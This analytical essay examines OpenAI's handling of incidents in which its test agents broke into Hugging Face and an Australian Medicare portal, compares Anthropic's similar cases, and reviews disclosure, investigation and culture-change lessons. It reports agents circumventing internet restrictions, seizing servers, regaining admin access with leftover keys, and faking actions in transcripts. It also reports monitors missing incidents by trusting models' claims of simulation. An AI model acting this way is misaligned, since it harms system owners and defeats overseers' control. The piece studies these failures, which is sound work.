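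No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and had worked extensively since the attack to understand it.

By OpenAI's own account, staff knew before the attack of one loss of control, having found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server. The company restarted the tests anyway. The complaint is therefore slightly wrong, in OpenAI's favour, when it describes the company as claiming that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it.

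That restart is the best evidence for Bonta's explanation. OpenAI restarted within two days, before finding out what its agents had been doing, as a company that puts speed first would. But a company that sincerely believed it had fixed the problem might have done the same. To decide between these explanations, a court would need messages from those days showing that somebody saw the danger and chose the schedule over it. The lawsuit could uncover such messages, but nobody has published any. Much of the complaint tries to show that the attack was foreseeable, which would establish that OpenAI was careless but not why.

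Culture could have played a part even if nobody made that choice consciously. In Schein's terms, the staff may have shared a basic assumption that a test continues unless somebody proves it is doing harm. Such an assumption would explain why work continued after each of the three warnings, even though different people apparently handled them. But three warnings that came before a famous attack are a biased sample, so I would be more confident if OpenAI disclosed how often its staff stop runs after similar alerts.

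### What Anthropic's late discovery changes

OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit is partly right. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both admitted their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Anthropic began checking its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July, the earliest from April. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company had given no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught it.

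The true delay was longer. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that its models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic now also had reason to doubt reasoning monitors. Some new ones it tried on the records missed the worst incident because they relied on the model's written reasoning that it was all a simulation.

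| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known case | May 2026 | January 2026 |
| How the models reached the internet | They got around restrictions | A configuration error left it open |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined one attack | Seven separate runs, each with one agent |
| Warnings that staff saw beforehand | At least three | None that Anthropic has disclosed |
| How the company found out | An internal alert, then contact with Hugging Face | A search of old records, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |

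Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI on governance in the AI Safety Index, yet its models broke into strangers' systems months before the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic took longer to find out. A break-in during testing is therefore weak evidence that a company has an unusually bad culture. This counts against the claim that OpenAI's culture caused the attack, at least if the claim is that a rival with a better culture would have avoided such incidents.

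Even if every major AI company has the same problem, that doesn't clear OpenAI. They may all be moving too fast, in which case Pusateri's answer would be an admission about the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic also failed in different ways. As far as anyone outside knows, nobody at Anthropic was looking, which is a failure of security mindset. People at OpenAI saw the problem, and the company carried on anyway.

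Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, the security company, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whether anybody was responsible for reviewing the logs. He was still waiting for an answer on 2 September. If somebody had noticed, Anthropic's case will look much more like OpenAI's. If nobody had, we can't tell from Anthropic's record whether its staff would have stopped the tests after a warning like the one on 27 June.

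## The first weeks after a public failure

A company that learns its agents have broken into somebody else's system has seven tasks:

1. Stop the activity.
2. Tell the people it harmed.
3. Tell regulators.
4. Preserve the evidence.
5. Appoint investigators.
6. Publish what happened.
7. Correct the record when the facts change.

The tasks overlap, and the fourth has to begin alongside the first, because shutting a system down can destroy the record of what it did. The choices are hard because the company has to start most of the tasks before it fully knows what happened.

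### Stopping the activity

A narrow stop shuts down only the test that caused concern. Other work can continue, and the stop is enough if the diagnosis is right. OpenAI's fix of 5 July was narrow, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. A broad stop delays research and may prove unnecessary, but it doesn't depend on a diagnosis that nobody has had time to check.

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July. According to its technical report, by 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 25 July the company also stopped training and running models derived from the main one. It then found another version from the same family still in use and shut that down on 29 July. The whole shutdown took nine days, which suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of where these models were running.

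The events of 19 July support a broad shutdown, because shutting down only the first model would not have prevented them. Agents running on a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

### Telling those harmed

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about its agents' role on 20 July, the day it made the connection. It was much slower with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia) and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

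- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of old agent runs.
- On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office.

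OpenAI had therefore known for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the government. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney and called OpenAI's response "not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to raise it with technical people (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

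Waiting for facts before sending warnings has some merit. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and vague or mistaken warnings on that scale would waste a lot of other people's time. But Services Australia could have started closing the hole in August without knowing why the agent had gone there. The agency had no other warning to rely on, and Kwon agreed that it might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written.

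The second explanation points to a different mistake. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. Nobody has shown that staff followed this policy in the Medicare case, but their email looked like that kind of report because it described a "security vulnerability" and went to a security inbox. After an intrusion, an agency also has to make legal and political decisions that the person who sorts tip-offs can't make. The company should phone a named senior official as well as write to the security team, and keep trying until somebody confirms that they understand.

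The first message can be short, but it should cover what the agent reached, what the company doesn't know yet, what the recipient should check now, and when to expect the next update. European data protection law similarly gives organisations, in general, 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator and lets them supply the details in stages. Kwon said OpenAI now notifies people before it fully understands an incident, and that it had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

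### Telling regulators

Lawyers often advise saying little to regulators, because first accounts are frequently wrong and a false statement to the government can be a crime. Accurate statements can also be used against the company in court, as when California's complaint cited OpenAI's own admissions. Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* quotes Chris Parker, a business professor at the University of Virginia, who suggests product recalls as a model. In a recall, companies have incentives to disclose defects and face credible consequences if they don't act.

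Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, did itself serious harm by being only partly candid about a crash. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise's staff met regulators and city officials the next day. They planned to show the video without explaining it, but in some meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it properly. The staff did not point out the dragging.

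Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's response, interviewed 88 people and published its findings in January 2024. More than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision. The firm criticised poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established intent to hide the facts.

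California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business soon afterwards, though it also had commercial reasons.

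If Cruise's staff had told officials that the car dragged the woman after stopping, they would still have faced an investigation, but probably not an accusation of concealment. Lawyers should check a statement to a regulator for accuracy without removing the worst fact, which the company should put first.

### Preserving the evidence

On 5 July OpenAI rightly preserved the storage of its compromised server before rebuilding it. Two weeks later the evidence was harder to trust. The outside review of the attack, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), relied partly on a copy of the agents' message board made on 20 July, when agents already had administrator access to the cluster running the server. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. It also estimated that about 7% of the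 transcripts it evaluated contained actions the agents had faked, all in small tests.

This is another reason to store logs where no agent can change them. The company also needs to tell employees immediately to keep their messages, including any on personal phones, because agent transcripts can't show why people let a test continue.

The model involved in a failure is also evidence. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, which is safest for everyone else, but METR then couldn't test it. A company could instead keep one working copy on an isolated machine for approved investigators, if it trusts the isolation more than it did before the incident.

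### What makes an investigation independent

The company's own engineers should do the first investigation because they know the systems and can start immediately. But they may be investigating their friends or their own decisions. OpenAI had its board's Safety and Security Committee oversee the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). That committee had already been overseeing OpenAI's safety practices, so it was partly judging its own work.

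OpenAI also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers because this may let them withhold the findings in a lawsuit. Managers can then find out what went wrong without informing their opponents, but the public may never see the findings. Courts don't always allow companies to withhold them, and in 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on its data breach that it had commissioned this way.

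An investigation's independence depends on who appoints the investigators, what they may see, and who can edit the report. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, is a useful comparison for METR's review with Redwood Research:

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The agency, under federal law | OpenAI, by agreement |
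| Who pays | The government | No fee, but OpenAI gave free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
| Who sets the questions | The agency | OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven |
| Access to evidence | It can compel companies to produce it | OpenAI chose what to provide, though the reviewers could ask for more |
| Control of the report | The board approves it, and companies can submit their views | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

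Three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. AI agents did much of the analysis, and the reviewers had enough material to establish a lot about how the attack was organised.

The agreement's scope was too narrow to judge OpenAI. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The period OpenAI set began on 26 June, earlier than press accounts suggested, so it included the alert of 27 June. But none of the seven questions was about how staff responded to that alert, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

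In July, METR had called for broader investigations that would also trace the causes in training and examine whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could provide basic facts sooner. The review was narrower, and no independent group has published the broader investigation.

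OpenAI's power to edit the report seems to have done limited damage. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made changes in response. More worryingly, METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. This affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this problem because it can investigate without an invitation.

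A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have NTSB-level access and editorial independence, required by law if companies wouldn't offer them. That is reasonable for serious incidents. The inquiries into the Columbia shuttle disaster and the Texas City explosion examined managers as well as equipment, and an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack should do the same. Until the law requires such an inquiry, a company can let investigators choose their own questions and can limit its redactions to categories such as trade secrets and unrepaired flaws. Someone acceptable to both sides could settle disputes about what belongs in those categories.

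### Publishing and apologising

OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement in the attack on 21 July, the day after discovering it. Waiting until it was certain would have avoided some errors, but other companies needed to know what agents could now do, and Hugging Face's users needed to know who had broken in.

OpenAI's first post (2026) had the faults one would expect in something written in a day. OpenAI called the main model "pre-release", but explained a week later that it had never intended to release the model. It also did not mention that the agents had used accounts on four other services. More seriously, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" directly after describing the break-in at Hugging Face. Readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had noticed the attack itself, when it had learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. The updates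 of 28 and 29 July did not clear this up.

The post contained no apology. Its headline was that OpenAI and Hugging Face were partnering to address a security incident, and the text invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*.

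Whether an apology helps depends partly on the offence. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks, 2004) reports two experiments on this. Students acting as managers watched a recorded interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. In one version she had not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. In the other she had knowingly broken them to please a client, a failure of integrity. She either apologised or denied responsibility. An apology repaired the students' trust better than a denial after the competence failure, but a denial worked better after the integrity failure.

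Kim and colleagues argue that people think anyone can make a mistake and learn from it, but take a single admitted deception as evidence of bad character. An apology for dishonesty therefore confirms suspicions about the apologizer's character.

In the experiment, an accountant accused of dishonesty kept more trust by apologising than by denying the accusation if later evidence showed she was guilty, but denial worked better if the evidence cleared her. This suggests that denial isn't always the best response for a company accused of dishonesty.

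Suppose a denial that people believe preserves one unit more trust than an apology, and a denial they discover is false loses four units more. Denial then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. The chance was far higher here, because Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, OpenAI's staff could talk, and prosecutors could demand documents. Denying a true accusation is also a lie, which should be reason enough not to do it. The Medicare breach was a harder test of honesty because the victim might never have found out, so a denial was more likely to work. Parker's penalties for failing to disclose are most useful in such cases.

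The experiments had students judge a stranger for a few minutes, so the results may not apply to a public that watches a company for months. They also suggest that companies will prefer to describe their failures as incompetence. Kwon explained the Medicare delay that way, whereas California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, which is a charge against its integrity, and an apology can't settle which description is true.

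Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz (2009) looked at what an organisation must do as well as say, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*. They proposed four stages:

- **Immediate response:** acknowledge the failure, express regret, announce an investigation and act against known causes.
- **Diagnosis:** find out accurately, promptly and openly what caused it.
- **Reform:** change whatever the diagnosis found at fault, and apologise and make amends where appropriate.
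- **Evaluation:** check whether the changes have worked.

This is a theory, not an experimental result, and it concerns employees' trust in their own organisation, but the order is sensible. OpenAI partly reversed it on 26 August by publishing a plan that included new rules about who can stop a test while it was still reviewing how staff had handled the early warnings. It had to repair its network without delay, but it could have called the new rules provisional until it knew why the old ones had failed.

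Making amends is easy to overlook, and a company should ask its victims what they need before it decides what to offer. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences.

### Correcting the record

Any company that publishes early will have to correct itself. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that Hugging Face's account of the attack ran to 23 pages when OpenAI had added only seven bullet points to its own. But Hugging Face's account gave the impression that the agents had also hacked Modal, a cloud company, when they had actually used an unsecured application that one of Modal's customers was running. Hugging Face quietly changed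 its post. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its own, which is better practice because people who read the first version can see what changed.

Correcting the record also means adding incidents the company left out. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials knew but had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI answered that this wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI then conceded, in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*, that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents.

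OpenAI published the standards on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Employees can flag a possible incident, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI may publish before it finishes investigating, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Mint reports that the company promised to err towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

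The six reports left out the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia about it six days earlier. There was good reason to wait, because publishing before the agency had repaired its portal could have helped other attackers. But Australians then heard about the breach from their prime minister. OpenAI had said only that the six reports were not a complete account, and never told the public that it was holding anything back to allow time for repairs.

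The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI's leaders decide which cases qualify. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. A simple rule would be to report every case in which an agent enters a system without the system owner's permission, even if it does no damage. The company would tell the owner at once, and tell the public when the owner had fixed the vulnerability or a set deadline had passed, whichever came first.

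## Evidence that an organisation's culture can be changed

OpenAI's reporting framework will work only if its staff report things they would once have left unreported. Most reforms after a failure need a similar change in behaviour, and companies usually announce the change before anyone can tell whether it has happened. Researchers have tested ways to change behaviour in factories and hospitals, though many of the experiments were small and short. Whole organisations have tried to change over decades after a disaster, but nobody can know how they would have done without the reforms.

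### Experiments on supervisors

Dov Zohar, whose 1980 survey asked workers how seriously their managers took safety, later tried to get supervisors to pay more attention to it. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002), he gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often their conversations with workers dealt with safety. Researchers measured this by repeatedly asking workers about their most recent exchange with their supervisor. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety was a high priority.

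*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports that in 18 groups whose supervisors got feedback, the share of exchanges that concerned safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell and safety climate scores improved in these groups, while 18 control groups did not change. The programme targeted supervisors and their managers, so the workers seem to have changed because their bosses did.

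Zohar and Luria then tried a similar method at an oil refinery with 121 workers and 13 supervisors. In the refining section, the share of exchanges about safety rose from about 35% to 50% during three months of feedback. After the feedback stopped, it kept rising, reaching about 70%. Zohar and Luria thought senior managers had by then changed what they expected of supervisors. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else at the refinery could have contributed.

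A later experiment was more rigorous. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, studied a metal manufacturer with 364 workers in 26 teams. They assigned half the supervisors at random to receive feedback. Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor in their last conversation. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two private sessions, six weeks apart, to look at the team's average ratings and set goals. These were the results before and after:

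| | Teams with feedback | Control teams |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 |
| Safe behaviour, by workers' own account (1 to 5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 |
| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 |

The audit is the most convincing result. Two outside consultants walked round and checked for hazards, without knowing which teams were in which group. Supervisors who knew that somebody would ask about their conversations might have got better ratings from their workers just by mentioning safety more often, but talk alone wouldn't have improved what the consultants saw.

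Still, the study covered one company, with 13 supervisors in each group, and the researchers took their last measurements only six to eight weeks after the programme ended. They didn't count injuries. The workers also heard much less about speed, and a company under pressure to launch might not tolerate that for long.

An AI company could easily copy the method, since two graduate students with about an hour's training ran the feedback sessions. Somebody outside the management line could ask a few randomly chosen engineers on each team what their manager seemed to care about in their last conversation, then give each manager the team's average. The managers' bosses should see the figures too, as they did in Zohar's first experiment.

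### Infections in Michigan and England

Patients in intensive care often have a catheter (a thin tube) in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, that tried to prevent these infections. Staff followed five procedures, including washing their hands, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine and removing catheters patients no longer needed. They used a checklist and, except in emergencies, stopped colleagues who skipped a step. Each unit also ran a programme to improve its safety culture.

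The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within 18 months. (One patient with a catheter for one day is one catheter-day.) The researchers estimated a 66% reduction after adjusting for differences between hospitals. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) found that the lower rates lasted another 18 months.

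Culture was only part of this programme, and the researchers didn't test the parts separately. They also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock the antiseptic chlorhexidine. Before the project, 19% of the hospitals had it in their catheter kits, and six weeks after the letter 64% had it in their catheter carts. Some of the benefit probably came from having the antiseptic within reach. The study had no control group, because every unit wanted to take part and to choose when to start. In addition, 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme.

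England tried to reproduce the result in more than 200 units through a programme called Matching Michigan, which ran from 2009 to 2011. The infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48, but units still waiting to join improved just as fast. Units joined in stages, and each new group started with about the rate that the previous group had reached after training. Infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell in parallel.

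The English programme may have had some effect that this comparison doesn't show, because its materials were on a public website from the start and units on the waiting list may have tried to keep up with the others. But English hospitals had also been under government pressure to reduce infections for years, and that pressure may have been enough to reduce them without the programme.

For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing English units. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one transformed its practices and culture, five did more of what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. In Michigan, staff from all the units had met every six months, and the organisers had asked infection specialists from outside the units to report infection rates. English staff attended two training days, and their units decided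 for themselves how to collect the data. Many saw the programme as one more order from the government.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues think the original effect in Michigan was probably real, because hospitals that used the programme in a later randomised trial elsewhere improved faster than the general trend. The English result is still a good reason to distrust before-and-after figures. An AI company that reports fewer incidents after a reform should compare itself with rivals that didn't make the reform, since the whole industry may be improving under the same pressure.

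### What the reviews found

Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues screened 4,239 records for well-designed studies of culture change itself and found two, which they reported in *The effectiveness of strategies to change organisational culture to improve healthcare performance* (2011). In one, a hospital's leaders used Schein's ideas to promote handwashing. Soap use there rose to 2.7 times its earlier level, but it also rose to 1.8 times at the comparison hospital. The other study tested a workshop on "spirit at work" in a unit caring for elderly people. Staff turnover fell from 10.5% to 2.6% in that unit, while it rose in a similar one.

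Both studies compared one site with one other, so any difference between the two sites could explain the result. Parmelli and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not identify "any effective, generalisable strategies to change organisational culture". Their review showed that hardly anyone in healthcare had properly tested ways to change culture by 2009, not that culture can't change. It also excluded factories, where Zohar did his work.

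Programmes often improve survey scores. *Interventions to Increase Patient Safety in Long-Term Care Facilities* describes an earlier review in which 16 of 20 studies of team training found a significant improvement in staff awareness of safety culture. But *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care* describes an evaluation of Britain's Safer Patients Initiative that compared four hospitals in the programme with 18 that were not. Only one of 11 changes in survey measures favoured the programme.

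*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that programmes to improve safety climate had modest effects, mostly over short periods. Engineering controls, such as guards on machines, prevented more injuries than these programmes did, especially when workers didn't have to decide whether to use them. For an AI company, this suggests giving agents no internet access by default before spending much on reminding researchers to switch it off.

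### Four organisations after a failure

Experiments on a few dozen teams can't show whether a whole organisation can reform, so the rest of the evidence comes from case histories. These are easy to misread, because an organisation that has just had a disaster will often do better afterwards whatever it changes. Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean. For example, a company that averages one major accident every ten years has a 61% chance of going five years after an accident without another, even if it reforms nothing.

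People also prefer to retell successes. Microsoft's 2002 security reform looked like a success for years. The American nuclear power industry, the US Navy's submarine force, Siemens and Uber's self-driving unit all made serious changes after a failure, but the evidence that the changes worked is much better for some than for others.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, blamed a widespread conviction that reactors were already safe enough. It told the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. By December the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a reactor joined. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

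Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team, which includes people who run reactors at other companies, watches the staff at work. INPO grades the plant but doesn't publish the grade. The political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the chief executives heard one another's grades at a yearly meeting. They cared because the public would blame all of them for the next accident, whichever company had it. The industry's mutual insurer also required its members to belong to INPO and took the grades into account when it set premiums.

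Peer pressure from INPO had limits. According to Rees, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its case with the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988. The shutdown had made INPO's private criticism much harder to ignore.

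The nuclear industry measured its progress partly by counting automatic emergency shutdowns, which indicate that something has gone wrong. In 2010 INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven a year in the early 1980s and by then had none. That fall, over three decades, is too large to be regression to the mean.

We can't credit INPO with all of the improvement, however. The NRC issued many new rules after the accident, companies bought realistic control-room simulators, and engineers fixed early faults in plants that were new at the time. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) found that selling reactors to competitive companies, which often ran several reactors, was associated with about 10% better operating performance. But most of the fall in emergency shutdowns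 came before those sales began in the late 1990s, so the sales can't explain it. The new rules and INPO arrived together, and nobody has been able to separate their effects.

Unplanned shutdowns also cost the owner money, so a company could reduce them without caring much about safety. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a valve had stuck open in 1977, showed how misleading this measure could be. In March 2002 workers there found that acid leaking through a cracked nozzle had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The hole went through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining, roughly a centimetre thick, to hold back the pressure.

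The staff had seen warnings for years. When they cleaned the lid in 2000, they left deposits of boric acid on it, and rust was clogging the air monitors' filters so fast that staff had to change them every day or two. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded it to wait until February. FirstEnergy later investigated and blamed managers who focused on production and did the minimum the rules required. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million over false statements its staff made to the regulator.

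INPO's visits were supposed to catch such problems but had not uncovered the leak. The General Accounting Office (2004), which investigates for the US Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* that the NRC had asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. The NRC later estimated that the plant's chance of core damage in the year before the discovery had been about 6 in 1,000, or 60 times the design limit of one in 10,000.

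Davis-Besse was one of about 100 American reactors, and none of them has had a meltdown since 1979, so it doesn't negate the industry's improvement. But it shows that a plant's culture can decay in a reformed industry while the figures everyone watches stay good.

### The Navy's submarines after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in the sea. The reactor then shut down, and ice probably blocked the air lines that should have emptied the ballast tanks and lifted the boat. The shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 similar joints before the boat sailed. About 14% of those tested were below standard, but nobody tested the rest.

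The Navy started its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, that December. It covers only the parts that keep water out and those that let a flooding boat recover. The Navy limited how deep submarines without a SUBSAFE certificate could dive, so a captain or programme manager who wanted a fully usable boat had to satisfy the people who issued the certificates.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) explains how SUBSAFE divides authority. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has accepted. A third group checks that everyone has complied. Certification depends on "objective quality evidence", meaning facts from measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. A weld with no record doesn't count as sound, however confident the welder is. Teams audit both the boats and the shipyards, and staff relearn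 the story of the Thresher in regular training.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since SUBSAFE began it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not been through the full programme. Many of the early losses involved primitive boats, so 1946 to 1963 is a fairer comparison. The Navy lost three submarines in that period, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2026, and the chance of losing no more than one would be about 1 in 3,000. Even if a smaller fleet halved the expected losses, the chance would be only about 3%.

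So luck and regression to the mean are poor explanations. Better technology is a more plausible one, because the Navy replaced many brazed pipe joints with welded ones and improved the system for emptying the ballast tanks, although SUBSAFE required much of this work. The Soviet and Russian navies also had new technology, but they lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 2000, though their different designs and budgets limit the comparison. In 2005 the USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the crew brought the boat to the surface.

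SUBSAFE is the best evidence that an organisation can stay reformed for decades. It's weaker evidence that people's beliefs changed, because a shipyard worker who thought the paperwork was silly would still have had to complete it.

### Siemens after its bribery scandal

In November 2006 German police raided offices of the engineering company Siemens. American authorities later said it had paid about $1.4 billion in bribes to foreign officials between 2001 and 2007. Until 1999 German companies could deduct foreign bribes from their taxes, and many employees had treated them as a cost of doing business. Changing the law wasn't enough to end the practice at Siemens, which continued for years afterwards.

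The chairman and the chief executive of Siemens both left in 2007. The new chief executive, Peter Löscher, was the first from outside the company. In *The CEO of Siemens on Using a Scandal to Drive Change* (2012), he wrote that within months he had replaced about 80% of the top executives, 70% of those one level down and 40% of the level below that. Siemens put its bank accounts under central control, restricted the use of outside consultants, who had passed on many of the bribes, and tied part of senior managers' bonuses to compliance. Its compliance staff grew from fewer than 100 to more than 500.

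Siemens also offered an amnesty. For a few months, employees below the top level could describe what they knew without losing their jobs, though the company couldn't promise them protection from prosecutors. More than 100 came forward. This resembles aviation's protection for people who report their own mistakes, except that these employees had broken the law on purpose. The company presumably decided it needed the information more than it needed to punish everyone.

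Outsiders enforced the rest of the changes. In December 2008 Siemens settled with American and German authorities for about $1.6 billion in total. It also accepted a monitor, the former German finance minister Theo Waigel, who spent four years checking its controls and reporting to the American authorities.

Those controls were easy to count, but bribery is hard to measure because it is secret. A fall in known cases could mean that employees had stopped paying bribes or had got better at hiding them. In 2013 Siemens told Brazil's competition authority that it had taken part in a cartel for train and metro contracts. A company that still wanted to protect its old ways would have been less likely to confess, but Siemens may also have wanted to avoid penalties, which the first company to confess to a cartel can escape.

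The change at Siemens was real, but prosecutors and new leaders probably explain much of it, which suggests that the old managers wouldn't have made it by themselves. An AI company that keeps every executive who ran it before a failure is trying to change without the new leadership that Siemens had.

### Uber's self-driving unit after Tempe

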